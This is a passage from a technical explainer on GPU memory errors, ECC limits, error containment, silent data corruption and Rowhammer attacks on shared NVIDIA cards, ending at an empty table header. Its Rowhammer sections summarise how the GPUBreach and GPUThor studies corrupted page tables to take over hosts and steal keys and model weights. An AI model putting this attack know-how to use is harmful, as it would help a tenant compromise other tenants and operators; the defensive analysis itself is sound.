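The hardware uses the count for the whole block to tell one flip from two. One flip makes the count odd, while two flips leave it even but make at least one group fail. Three flips also make it odd, so the hardware treats them as one. In the last row, it changes a correct check bit, and every group then passes. The program receives 0000 instead of 1011 without any warning, an example of silent data corruption.

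Larger codes catch some triple flips, because some combinations of failed groups don't match any position, but they can't catch all of them. Three independent flips in the same small block are very unlikely, so the missed ones matter mostly when neighboring cells fail together or someone is causing the flips.

### Check bits on a real card

NVIDIA doesn't publish the exact error-correcting code its cards use. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *GPUThor* that earlier analysis suggests workstation cards with GDDR6 store two bytes of check data for every 32 bytes of ordinary data. They assume this means one check byte for each 16 data bytes.

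On a 48 GB RTX A6000, ECC check data takes up 3 GB, or 6.25% of the memory. Moving that data also slows the card, by up to 10% according to *GPUHammer*. Customers therefore have a reason to turn ECC off, and AWS and Google let them do so on virtual machines with a GPU. The A100 and H100 use HBM, which has separate space for check bits, so ECC doesn't reduce the memory that programs can use on those cards.

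If the assumption about 16-byte blocks is right, those GDDR6 cards can't have full SECDED. Counting shows why. Eight check bits can produce 2⁸ = 256 different combinations of passed and failed checks, and the hardware has nothing else to go on. A block of 128 data bits and 8 check bits has 136 bits in total, which need the following combinations:

1. One combination has to mean that nothing is wrong.
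2. Each of the 136 possible single flips needs its own combination, or the hardware wouldn't know which bit to repair.
3. Now choose any one bit and let it flip together with each of the other 135. These double flips produce 135 different combinations, and none of them may match a single flip, or the hardware would repair the wrong bit.

That makes 1 + 136 + 135 = 272 combinations, but only 256 exist, so some double flips must look like single ones. In general, a block needs twice as many combinations as it has bits.

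| Data bits | Check bits | Combinations needed | Combinations available | Full SECDED possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7 | 142 | 128 | No |
| 64 | 8 | 144 | 256 | Yes |
| 128 | 8 | 272 | 256 | No |
| 128 | 9 | 274 | 512 | Yes |

The cards may instead treat all 32 data bytes as one block with 16 check bits, which would need only 544 of the 65,536 possible combinations. Both layouts use 6.25% of the memory, so that figure doesn't show which one NVIDIA chose. An operator shouldn't assume that a GDDR6 card reports every double flip.

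All of this concerns system-level ECC, in which the GPU creates check bits when it writes data and tests them when it reads the data back. It therefore also covers errors on the wires between the memory chips and the GPU, and the driver can count the errors found. Some newer memory chips also have on-die ECC, which repairs flipped bits inside the chip before the data leaves it but doesn't protect the data on its way to the GPU.

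A card with on-die ECC still needs system-level ECC, because a simple on-die code can even add errors. Suppose the small example had no eighth bit, and bits 5 and 6 flipped. Groups 1 and 2 would fail, so the chip would treat the double flip as a single flip in position 3 and change that bit too. The GPU would then receive three wrong data bits instead of two.

NVIDIA (2023) protects some of the GPU's caches and other on-chip memory with SECDED and the rest with parity. Parity is a single check bit that can detect one flipped bit but can't repair it. Background radiation can therefore cause an uncorrectable error in a healthy card, and NVIDIA replaces a card for these errors only after more than four of them.

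### From a bad cell to a spare row

On NVIDIA's Volta cards, an uncorrectable error affected every workload running on the GPU. The A100 introduced error containment, which limits the damage to the program that encountered the error. NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors* describes what happens on current cards:

1. A program reads damaged data, and the hardware detects an error that it can't correct.
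2. The driver terminates that program so that it can't pass the bad data on.
3. The driver marks the surrounding page of memory as unusable, which NVIDIA calls page offlining. No program can allocate that page from then on.
4. Other programs keep running, and new ones can start.
5. At the next reset, the GPU permanently replaces the faulty row of cells with a spare one. This is called row remapping, and it makes the page usable again.

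The terminated program loses whatever it had in GPU memory. A language-model service has to reload its weights, and a training job has to go back to its last saved copy. ECC and containment protect a tenant from using bad data, but they don't keep its program running.

A GPU can run out of spare rows. Each bank, a section of a memory chip, has eight, and the GPU can remap at most 512 rows in total. Remapping also fails if an error occurs in a row that the GPU has already replaced. NVIDIA considers any such failure grounds for replacing the card.

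Many cards have only part of this protection. According to NVIDIA, Ampere and Ada cards outside the A100's class, including the GDDR6-based A40, RTX A6000 and L40, can remap rows but have neither error containment nor page offlining. Lin and colleagues report that one uncorrectable error on an Ampere workstation card stops every kernel on the GPU and makes the card unusable until someone resets it. If tenants take turns on one of these cards, a bad memory cell in one tenant's data makes them all lose their work.

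None of those GDDR6 cards supports MIG, so for years any card with MIG also had error containment. The RTX PRO Blackwell cards, which combine MIG with GDDR7, may have changed that. NVIDIA now lists error containment for Blackwell, but the document covers errors in HBM, so the listing may not apply to GDDR7 cards. Before sharing a GDDR7 card, an operator should ask NVIDIA what happens to the other instances after an uncorrectable error.

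Error containment works on an A100 or H100 with or without MIG. It probably does little for programs that share the card through MPS, because a fatal error in one program normally ends all of them.

### When the other instances survive

The driver reports GPU errors in the host's log under numbers that NVIDIA calls Xids. Xid 94 means that the error was contained, and Xid 95 means that it was not. NVIDIA's example of an Xid 94 message with MIG on names the GPU instance where the error occurred.

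After an Xid 94, the owner of the affected program has to restart it. Other programs can keep running until the operator finds a convenient time to reset the card.

NVIDIA's documents are less consistent about Xid 95. According to *Xid Errors*, the error affects several applications, and the operator has to reset the GPU before they can restart. According to *GPU Node Triage*, the operator should reboot the machine immediately if the GPU isn't using MIG, but otherwise should let the work in the other instances finish and then reset the GPU. But NVIDIA also warns that a rare uncontained error might affect all the workloads on a GPU, and doesn't exclude GPUs that use MIG.

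Most likely, an uncontained error usually stays within one GPU instance, where it may affect every program, but can occasionally hit hardware that all the instances need. NVIDIA doesn't say this directly. The operator can check which recovery action the driver recommends. NVIDIA's *Error Recovery and Response Flags* explains the possible actions, and the table combines them with the advice for each kind of error.

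| Event on a card with MIG | Who loses work | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit | Nobody | Nothing |
| Contained error (Xid 94) | The program that read the bad data | Restarts it, and resets the card when convenient |
| Error with the recommendation "drain and reset" | Programs in the affected instances | Starts no new work, lets the rest finish, then resets the card |
| Error with the recommendation "reset" | Everyone on the card | Ends all programs and resets the card |
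| Error with the recommendation "reboot" | Everyone on the machine | Restarts the operating system |

Even "drain and reset" affects the other workloads on the card, because they must be off it before the reset. A batch job may finish within an hour, but an AI service normally runs indefinitely, so its owner has to move it to another card or accept an interruption.

A reset can also affect more than one card. Some A100 servers connect their GPUs through NVSwitch, a chip that carries traffic between them, and control it with a program called Fabric Manager. If that program isn't running, the operator has to reset all the connected GPUs together. Tenants on healthy cards would then lose work because of a memory error on a card they don't use. Servers of the Hopper generation and later don't have this restriction.

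Most GPU faults don't involve memory cells. If a program reads past the end of an array, normally only that program crashes, and the card keeps working. A failure in the GPU System Processor (GSP), the small processor that runs much of the card's management firmware, is more serious because all the instances depend on it, so MIG can't contain the failure.

### Two and a half years on a research supercomputer

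The best public evidence about these errors comes from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer that researchers across the United States use for science and machine learning. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) analyzed the error logs of Delta's A100 and H100 cards in *Story of Two GPUs*. The H100s were part of GH200 modules, so ordinary H100 cards may behave somewhat differently.

| | A100 | H100 |
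|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Memory per GPU | 40 GB | 96 GB |
| Observation period | 895 days | 146 days |
| Total operating time | 9.6 million GPU hours | 2.1 million GPU hours |
| Uncorrectable memory errors | 34 | 24 |
| Average time between them on one GPU | 283,271 hours (32 years) | 88,768 hours (10 years) |
| Contained errors (Xid 94) | 13 | 14 |
| Uncontained errors (Xid 95) | 11 | 19 |
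| GSP failures | 3,857 | 3 |
| Average time to return a machine to service | 0.88 hours | 2.2 hours |

An uncorrectable memory error is rare for the owner of one card but routine for the operator of a large cluster. The H100s in the Delta cluster together had one about every six days.

Each H100 had these errors 3.2 times as often as each A100, mostly because it has 2.4 times as many memory cells that can fail. Per gigabyte, the H100's average time between errors was about a quarter shorter. Cui and colleagues suggest that lower voltages and taller stacks of memory chips, which are harder to cool, may explain this remaining difference. But with only 34 and 24 errors to compare, the difference per gigabyte could easily be chance, although the larger difference per card is unlikely to be.

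#### How often containment works

Cui and colleagues found that the recovery features handled 92% of uncorrectable memory errors on the H100s. The GPU remained usable after these errors, but the programs often still failed. All ten jobs that encountered a contained error, five on each type of card, failed, as did all five that encountered a double-bit flip on an H100.

The 92% also leaves out many containment failures. It is based on what happened after each of the 24 memory errors on the H100s, and containment failed in only about two cases. The logs for the same cards list 19 uncontained errors, so the other 17 or so must have started elsewhere, perhaps in the GPU's on-chip memory. One of the contained errors that the study describes came from an SM.

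The two types of card together logged 30 uncontained errors and 27 contained ones, which doesn't fit well with NVIDIA's description of uncontained errors as rare. One faulty GPU can log the same error several times, though, so there may have been fewer separate incidents. The absolute risk is low, since the H100s averaged about one uncontained error per 13 card-years of operation.

A single faulty card can badly distort such figures. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), which includes an earlier analysis of Delta, reports 38,905 uncontained errors, mostly from the testing phase before the machine opened to users. Only four of the 848 GPUs produced them, and one GPU accounted for 99%. In one case the error continued for 17 days and generated more than a million log entries. Nearly half of the 848 cards were A40s, which have no error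 containment, so these errors may not be representative of the A100. They still show that an operator has to monitor the logs, because the GPU won't always recover or shut down by itself.

#### Why spare rows failed

Row remapping failed eight times on the H100s and never on the A100s. Cui and colleagues attribute the failures to a shortage of spare rows, because the H100 has far more memory than the A100 but the same limit of 512.

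That explanation is unlikely because all the H100s together had only 24 uncorrectable memory errors in the period. No card could have used up its 512 spare rows unless most of them were already used before the study began. More likely, several errors hit the same bank or a row that the GPU had already replaced. In that case, replacing faulty cards sooner would help more than adding spare rows to each card. Delta's staff did replace two H100s because of memory errors and failed remapping.

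#### What an error cost in practice

Delta's staff normally reset a whole machine rather than one GPU. They first let the other jobs on it finish and accept no new ones. After one double flip on an H100, the job on that GPU failed within 11 seconds, but the machine didn't accept new work for 19 hours. Overall, each machine was available about 99.4% of the time with A100s and 99.3% with H100s, or nine to ten minutes of downtime a day.

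In another case, an H100 kept an error from spreading, and the driver ended the affected job. The machine began to shut down half a minute later and was back after about two minutes. This recovery was much faster, but any other tenant on the machine would still have lost its work despite the containment. Containment protects other tenants only if the operator's recovery software waits for them before restarting the machine.

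For tenants sharing an A100, the GSP was a much bigger risk than the memory. The study recorded 3,857 GSP failures and 34 uncorrectable memory errors. Over 99% of the GSP failures left the GPU unusable or led to another GSP failure. Only 31 jobs encountered a GSP failure, probably because many were repeats on cards that had already stopped working, but all 31 jobs failed. The study looked at whole GPUs rather than MIG instances, but a GSP failure on a card shared by seven tenants would have stopped all seven.

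The H100s had only three GSP failures, which Cui and colleagues credit partly to better drivers. AWS has advised customers to turn the GSP off for stability, which moves its work back to the host's processor. The comparison with the H100s suggests that an operator can make shared A100s more reliable by keeping the driver up to date than by focusing on memory faults.

### Wrong results from a GPU with perfect memory

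ECC compares data with check bits that the GPU calculated when it stored the data. If an SM multiplies two numbers incorrectly, the GPU stores the wrong answer with check bits that match it, so ECC doesn't detect the error.

In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 GPUs with this problem from the clusters where ByteDance, TikTok's owner, trains language models. The number of ECC errors on a card was unrelated to its wrong results. The cards' temperatures, clock speeds and status reports also looked normal. ECC had not failed, since all the corruption came from faults in the circuits that do the calculations and none came from memory.

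The errors were often hard to reproduce. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time they repeated the calculation that first raised suspicion, while one did so only about once in 100 million attempts. Some failed only with certain number formats or ranges of values. Four of the GPUs gave wrong results in matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models. All four were correct in the two 16-bit formats the researchers tried, but wrong in at least one 32-bit or 64-bit format.

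Testing new cards isn't enough to find these faults. Only a quarter of them appeared in tests before the cards went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

Hardware errors can look like ordinary software bugs. In one case, a GPU miscounted how many pieces of text it had to send to each part of a mixture-of-experts model. The program crashed later, in correct code, with a message about mismatched sizes. In another case, ten training runs started from the same saved model on the same machines, and several went wrong at different points. Engineers can spend days or weeks looking for a bug in such cases before they suspect the hardware.

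These faults seem to be much less common than uncorrectable memory errors. Zheng and colleagues cite a Meta report in which hardware failures interrupted training on 16,000 GPUs every 2.78 hours on average, and silent data corruption caused about 1.4% of those failures. That is roughly one case per 3.2 million GPU hours, compared with one uncorrectable memory error per 89,000 GPU hours on Delta's H100s. But Meta could count only the cases that somebody noticed.

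On a card with MIG, a defective SM would probably affect only the tenant whose instance contains it. This would protect the other tenants' results but also hide the problem, and the next tenant to receive that instance would get the same faulty SM. If a tenant reports strange results from one instance, the operator should test that part of the card before giving it to someone else.

The most reliable test is to run the same calculation on another GPU and compare the results bit by bit. Zheng and colleagues' system does this with the exact model and data that first caused trouble, and it has resolved 40 incidents at ByteDance. Both runs have to perform every step in the same order, because a different order can change the rounding, and therefore the result, even on healthy hardware. Checking the output of every kernel made training almost eight times slower. Checking only the data that GPUs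 send to each other added about 4% to training time, but it identified only the faulty GPU, not the faulty operation.

ECC also doesn't protect against software faults. Most of the serious errors on Delta's H100s were invalid memory accesses, which usually come from bugs in a program or driver. A program that writes a wrong value to a valid address causes no error, and neither does a file that was already damaged when the host copied it to the GPU.

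Tenants can detect some of these errors themselves. A service can calculate a checksum of its model's weights, a short number that changes if any of them change, and periodically compare it with the original. This would reveal a damaged file, a stray write or three bit flips that ECC had corrected wrongly. It wouldn't reveal an SM that calculates incorrectly with correct weights, so a tenant whose results are very important also has to repeat some calculations on a different card.

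## Can one workload deliberately corrupt another's memory?

On several NVIDIA workstation cards, a program can flip bits in another program's data without having access to that data. In 2026, researchers used such flips to take over a host computer, even with ECC turned on. The cards where they caused these flips use GDDR6 memory and don't support MIG. The same attack produced no flips on the one HBM card they tried.

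The technique is called Rowhammer. Researchers described it for ordinary computer memory in 2014 and first demonstrated it on a discrete graphics card in 2025.

### How reading one row changes another

A memory chip stores data in banks, each with thousands of rows of cells. To read any data, the chip has to open the whole row that contains it, which drains a little charge from cells in neighboring rows. The regular refresh normally restores this charge before any data is corrupted. But if a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighboring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit.

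The program needs no special rights, since it only reads its own data. Address translation controls which addresses the program can use, but it can't stop those reads from flipping bits in the next row, which on a shared card could hold another tenant's model weights.

Memory makers build a defense called Target Row Refresh (TRR) into their chips. It detects rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes the neighboring rows early. But TRR can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have repeatedly found ways to keep it from detecting the ones they are using. When TRR fails, ECC has to correct the flipped bits.

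### From eight flips to control of the host

The GPUHammer study of 2025 produced eight bit flips in four memory banks of an RTX A6000. A single flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, no better than random guessing among 1,000 categories.

Three more attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, followed in spring 2026. They targeted the page tables that the GPU uses to translate addresses. The GPU keeps these tables in its own memory, so Rowhammer can flip bits in them too. A flip in the wrong place makes an address point to memory that the program should not be able to reach. An attacker who gains control of the tables can read and change everything in GPU memory.

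In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this on a card where programs take turns. They stole secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library and copied a language model's weights. They also changed one instruction in NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations, which lowered the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero. The image models' weights stayed intact, so a tenant who compared their checksum with the original would have found nothing wrong.

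All three attacks also reached the host's main memory. The usual protection is the IOMMU, host hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device may access. GDDRHammer and GeForge took over the host only with the IOMMU off. That is the default on computers, according to a news report Schneier quotes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*.

GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU enabled. The driver has to let the GPU write to some of the host's memory, and it treats the data there as valid. The attackers corrupted that data to make the driver write where they wanted, which gave them full administrator rights on the host.

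ECC stopped all of these attacks, because they caused so few flips that it could repair each one separately. But many cards run without it. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

### GPUThor's flip rates

GPUThor, published in August 2026 by the same Toronto group as GPUHammer and GPUBreach, hammers memory much more intensely than either. The table shows Lin and colleagues' comparison of flip rates on the A6000 and the strongest result each attack achieved.

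| Attack | Flips per GB, ECC off | Took over the host | Worked with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | No | No |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | With the IOMMU off | No |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | With the IOMMU on | No |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | With the IOMMU off | No |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | With the IOMMU on | Yes |

GPUThor caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per GB, depending on which of four workstation cards it attacked. The best-known attack on ordinary DDR4 memory caused about 550,000 per GB, so the memory on these cards is now roughly as vulnerable as that in a typical computer.

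The headline claim of 500 to 23,500 times more flips than earlier attacks is a little misleading, because it compares GPUThor's result on the A5000 with earlier results on the A6000. On the A6000 alone, GPUThor caused about 150 times as many flips as GDDRHammer and 7,000 times as many as GPUHammer. The A5000 is simply a weaker card. Even with GPUHammer's older method, the researchers could take control of it within minutes:

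| Card | Flips per GB with GPUThor | Time to take control, GPUHammer's method | Time to take control, GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |

These times are for cards with ECC off. Anyone who rents out one of these cards with ECC off should assume a tenant can take control of it almost immediately.

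With this many flips, some fall close together. Across four banks on each card, the researchers found 387 places where two bits had flipped within the same 16 bytes and two where three had. SECDED can't repair any of these. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the pairs and both triples.

### What happened with ECC on

Lin and colleagues could test ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. They had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn ECC on. They caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption in four banks of the A6000.

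#### Crashes and worn-out cards

Without error containment, the A6000 needed a reset after each uncorrectable error, and the attack caused about one per hour. Lin and colleagues estimate that the A5000 would have one every 20 minutes.

They calculate that an attacker could keep an A6000 machine out of service for 5.5 hours a day if each recovery takes 0.3 hours. Recovery may take longer than that. Machines with A100s on the Delta supercomputer took 0.88 hours on average to return to service, and if the A6000 machine took as long, it would be down for nearly half the day.

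The attack can also use up the card's spare rows. After nine uncorrectable errors in one bank in less than 18 hours, the A6000 reported that it could no longer replace damaged rows. NVIDIA accepts such cards for replacement, so a dishonest owner could use Rowhammer to get a new one. A malicious tenant could do the same damage to the operator's card.

#### How the card handled multiple flips

The test also indicated how ECC works on these cards. The hardware sometimes repaired two flipped bits within the same 32 bytes, which a single SECDED code covering all 32 bytes couldn't have done. The hardware therefore probably protects each 16-byte half separately, with one check byte per half. That layout can't provide full SECDED, so in principle some double flips could also corrupt data silently, although the one silent corruption that Lin and colleagues found involved three flips.

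In that case, the hardware treated the three flipped bits as a single-bit error and changed a fourth bit. It logged a successful repair, and the program kept running with the wrong data.

Errors that ECC detected were still dangerous, because programs on the card could keep running for up to 10 milliseconds after a double bit flip and use the damaged data. The hardware had often made that data worse by trying to repair it, so a detected error left about five wrong bits on average.

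#### Two ways to take over the host

Both kinds of error let the researchers take over the host, but under different conditions. The silent corruption worked with the IOMMU enabled. Because nothing crashed, they had as much time as they needed and could reuse the method from GPUBreach.

With an uncorrectable error, the researchers had only 10 milliseconds, which made that method difficult, so they used a faster one that works only with the IOMMU off. They also assumed that the attacker already knew where the operating-system kernel keeps a certain piece of data. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were in a position that made this attack possible.

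| | Silent corruption | Uncorrectable error |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable errors in four banks | 1 | 26 |
| What happens to the attacker's program | Keeps running | Ends within 10 milliseconds |
| Host takeover shown with the IOMMU on | Yes | No |
| Host takeover shown with the IOMMU off | Not needed | Yes |

With both protections on, the takeover depended on a single triple flip. How often an attacker would find one is very uncertain. The four banks searched hold only about 1% of the A6000's memory, so the whole card may have many more places where a triple flip can occur, but searching each bank took about a day.

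The attack was also slow to prepare. Finding suitable bit flips without crashing the card took about four days, although the final step took less than two minutes. The attacker has to do this work on the target card itself, since each card has its own weak cells. The researchers had the machine to themselves, which made it easier to predict where data would be in memory, so the attack would probably be harder on a busy shared card.

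ECC therefore still helps a great deal. On the A6000, it turned an attack that took about a minute into one that took days.

#### Errors in the press coverage

Several news reports overstate the results. The researchers tried taking over the host with ECC on only from the A6000, but The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says the attack did so from all four cards. The 387 double and two triple flips come from the tests with ECC off, but the article gives them as results with ECC on. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) makes the same mistake about the triple flips.

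Reports also differ on how often the A6000 crashed. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives 11 uncorrectable errors in one bank in a day, or about one every two hours. That figure probably comes from an earlier version of the paper, written before the researchers tested four banks and found an average of 23.5 errors per bank per day.

A Kaspersky article from September 2026 makes the opposite error, calling the attacks unsuccessful on the grounds that the researchers couldn't run code of their choice. The paper reports that they did run such code and took over the host.

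### Would MIG keep the damage inside one instance?

Rowhammer flips bits in rows next to the ones the attacker reads, within the same memory bank. NVIDIA says that each GPU instance has its own memory controllers and its own address wires to the memory chips. If this means that each instance also has its own memory channels (the separate connections through which a GPU reaches its memory), then each bank belongs to only one instance. An attacker could then flip bits only in its own instance's data.

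This is an inference from NVIDIA's description, and neither of the two Toronto studies from 2026 confirms it. The four cards on which GPUThor caused flips don't support MIG, so the researchers couldn't have seen a flip cross between instances. The GPUBreach study left MIG out because operators mostly use it on HBM cards, where nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack.

Even if the inference is correct, it covers only direct damage to another tenant's data. The takeovers instead damaged the tables that translate the attacker's own addresses. If some of those tables are in the attacker's instance, separate banks wouldn't protect them. A damaged entry might then point to another instance's memory, unless the hardware also checks that every physical address belongs to the instance using it. NVIDIA's list of the parts it divides isn't enough to tell whether this could happen.

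An attacker who took over the host would defeat MIG completely, because the host's driver controls every instance. An operator can't rely on GPU memory partitions to stop an attacker who reaches host memory.

Programs that share one GPU instance, whether through compute instances or MPS, may have data in neighboring memory rows, so MIG doesn't prevent one program from flipping bits in another's data.

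#### HBM cards

Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on only one HBM card, an A30, which supports MIG. They tested 1 GB of its 24 GB and found no bit flips. That is a small sample, but even the least vulnerable of the four workstation cards had more than 72,000 flips per GB. If the A30 were equally vulnerable to the same attack, testing 1 GB would have been more than enough to reveal flips.

The result is weaker evidence about attacks designed for HBM, because the A30's memory may have a different version of TRR that this attack couldn't evade. HBM isn't immune in principle, since researchers have caused Rowhammer bit flips in HBM2 chips in the laboratory, outside a GPU.

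An operator also can't tell whether a card is vulnerable just from knowing that it has an Ampere chip and GDDR6 memory. Lin and colleagues write in their discussion that the attack worked on all the GDDR6 cards they tested from one family of Ampere chips. But their appendix lists two more from that family, the A10 and a laptop version of the RTX 3080, on which they found no bit flips. They also found none on workstation cards from the next generation, Ada.

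#### The argument about the A100

Lin and colleagues argue that GPUThor would still matter on an A100 if someone could cause enough bit flips there. Error containment and page offlining would limit the harm from double flips. But the A100 also relies on SECDED, so the hardware could record a triple flip as a successful repair, which would not trigger error containment.

The argument is sound, but it depends on three bit flips occurring in the same block. The Next Web cites a report that host takeover "can still work" on the A100, which sounds like a test result, but the researchers did not demonstrate any flips on an A100.

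Containment would make crashing an A100 less useful to an attacker. If the inference about separate banks is right, a tenant in a GPU instance would mostly damage its own data and stop its own program. But the tenant might still use up the spare rows in its banks, and the operator would then have to move everyone off the card and replace it.

#### Cards that combine MIG with GDDR7

The RTX PRO Blackwell cards use GDDR7 instead of HBM, which weakens the GPUBreach researchers' reason for leaving MIG out. According to The Next Web, the researchers found no bit flips on GDDR7, but the list of cards in their paper includes none with GDDR7.

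GDDR7 chips have on-die ECC. Lin and colleagues expect this to make errors harder to observe but not to stop multiple bit flips, because other researchers have attacked DDR5 memory with on-die ECC. Some Blackwell cards can also replace a whole memory channel after repeated failures, which would slow but not prevent an attack that relies on uncorrectable errors.

Operators currently have less evidence about these cards than about the A6000 or the A30. Using separate instances on one of these cards to isolate tenants who don't trust each other would mean relying on an untested combination of memory and partitions.

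### How NVIDIA's advice changed

NVIDIA published its first Rowhammer notice in July 2025, after GPUHammer. It urged customers to turn on ECC, noting that the researchers had shown that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem". The advice covered workstation and data-center cards from Volta to Blackwell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. NVIDIA also warned that the risk depends on the memory chips, the platform and its settings, according to The Hacker News (2025).

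That advice was reasonable at the time, and it would also have stopped the three attacks of spring 2026. But it depended on attackers causing only a few scattered bit flips. When the researchers told NVIDIA about GPUBreach in November 2025, the company replied that it might update the notice. They reported GPUThor on April 29, 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it secret until August 25.

The second notice came out in August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources for research, summarizes it for the sites in its network. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but no longer treats it as a complete defense:

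| | July 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | The main defense | One of several defenses |
| IOMMU | Not part of the main advice | Turn it on and check that it works |
| Error monitoring | Not part of the main advice | Watch for ECC errors, row remapping and unexpected resets |
| Sharing a card | Risk varies with the system | Review which tenants share GPUs and how they are separated |
| Choice of card | ECC on supported cards | Data-center cards where security matters more |

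OSG adds that a driver update alone can't fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory hardware.

According to OSG, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the takeover of the host. The researchers' results support "limit" but not "block". With the IOMMU on, they could use only one of the 27 suitable errors they had found on the A6000, but that one was enough to take over the host.

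NVIDIA's preference for data-center cards fits the test results. CyberInsider (2026) reports that, according to NVIDIA, the same attack caused no bit flips on the HBM2e and GDDR6X devices tested. Moving from an A6000 to an A100 also adds error containment and the option of MIG. The move should therefore reduce the risk, but it doesn't guarantee protection, for the same reasons that the A30 result doesn't.

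### Stronger codes

A code that repairs more flips would make Rowhammer attacks harder, but it needs more check bits. The counting argument for SECDED also gives a minimum number of check bits for such a code. To repair any two flips, the hardware needs a different combination of failed checks for each single flip and each pair, plus one for no error.

With 13 check bits, a block of 128 data bits grows to 141 bits. It needs 1 + 141 + 9,870 = 10,012 combinations, but 13 check bits provide only 8,192. With 14 check bits, it needs 10,154 of the 16,384 available. Protecting 16 bytes would therefore take at least 14 check bits instead of the current eight. The check data would grow from 6.25% to about 11% of the ordinary data, and a practical code might need more.

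The benefit of a code that repaired pairs of flips could still be large. In the four A5000 banks, GPUThor caused about 94,000 flips but only 306 pairs and two triples within 16 bytes. Each additional flip in a block was roughly 150 to 300 times rarer. Repairing pairs would leave an attacker on that card with two usable places instead of 308, although a better attack could create more.

Lin and colleagues suggest Chipkill, an error-correcting code used in servers that can repair data even when a whole memory chip fails. They warn that it could use more memory and bandwidth. Customers already have a reason to turn ECC off, and any added overhead would strengthen it.

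### Counting how often each row opens

Preventing bit flips would be better than repairing them. Per-Row Activation Counting (PRAC) gives every row its own counter, and the chip refreshes a row's neighbors when that row has been opened too many times. An attacker therefore can't hide one row among many others, whereas Target Row Refresh (TRR) can miss a row because it tracks only a few at once.

A related method, Refresh Management, gives a chip extra time for protective refreshes when programs have opened many rows. Some GDDR6X chips already use it, and Lin and colleagues suggest this may be one reason they found no bit flips on a card with that memory.

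Both methods require support in the memory hardware, so they can't protect an A6000 that is already in use. Researchers have studied them mainly for ordinary computer memory, and their effect on a GPU's speed is largely unknown. The extra refreshes also delay other reads. If tenants share a bank, one tenant might be able to learn from those delays how heavily another is using the bank.

A driver update could make attacks harder on existing cards. GPUBreach depended on the driver placing page tables near data that the attacker controlled. According to the researchers, the attack couldn't have worked if the page tables had a separate region of memory. Enforcing this separation would block a known route to the host, but one tenant could still damage another's weights.

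### What error counters can reveal

An attack that causes uncorrectable errors is easy to notice. Delta's A100s averaged one such error per GPU every 32 years, while GPUThor caused about one an hour. A broken card can look similar, as one of Delta's did. In either case, the operator should take the card out of service and find out who was using it.

A careful attacker would try to avoid such errors during the four days of preparation. The search would still cause many single-bit flips, which ECC corrects and counts, so a sudden rise in corrected errors may be the only warning before a takeover.

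Lin and colleagues found two problems with relying on these records:

- The counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops increasing. With ECC off, GPUThor caused more than 14,000 flips in an average A6000 bank, so an attack could reach that limit before it had finished with one bank.
- Silent corruption doesn't trigger row remapping. The card counts it as a corrected error, so the most dangerous event looks the same as a harmless one.

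The first problem matters less if the operator checks often and reacts to the first few hundred errors. A program that only compares totals at the end of each week could report that the card had recovered when the counter had merely stopped days earlier.

The counter can also help the attacker, because on the A6000 a program without administrator rights can read it and learn when a bit has flipped. Hiding the counter from tenants would remove that source of information, but the researchers could also detect a correction by timing their own program, which took about 3 milliseconds longer when ECC corrected an error.

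## How do containers, virtual machines and confidential computing change the protection?

Containers add little protection to a GPU instance, because all the containers on a host share one operating-system kernel and one NVIDIA driver. Virtual machines add more, since each has its own operating system and driver. Confidential computing also protects a tenant from whoever operates the machine, but NVIDIA's deployment documents list support for it only for tenants with at least one whole GPU.

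These outer layers matter because the driver sets MIG's boundaries and controls which program may use which instance, so anyone who takes over the driver can change those boundaries.

Ordinary bugs in this software can also weaken the partitions. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24197* describes a flaw in the part of the Linux driver that manages MIG. The driver set unsafe starting values for the hardware that routes memory traffic, so changing the layout could corrupt data or make the GPU hang. Wiz's *CVE-2026-24197* (2026), an entry by a cloud-security company, reports that NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 6.5 out of 10 and that it also affected the software that manages virtual GPUs. The listed consequence is denial of service, rather than one tenant reading another's data, but an operator who changes the layout while tenants are working should still install a corrected driver first.

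### From a container to the driver

A container is a set of ordinary programs that Linux allows to see only part of the host. Its programs reach the GPU in three steps:

1. The operator starts the container and specifies a GPU instance.
2. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs on the host with administrator rights, makes the instance's device files and the driver's libraries available inside the container.
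3. A program in the container calls those libraries, which pass its requests to the driver in the host's operating-system kernel.

The toolkit uses its administrator rights to prepare containers that may belong to an attacker, so a flaw in it can expose the whole host. NVIDIA has fixed at least four serious ones since 2024:

| Published | Affected toolkit versions | What an attacker could gain | Fixed in |
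|---|---|---|---|
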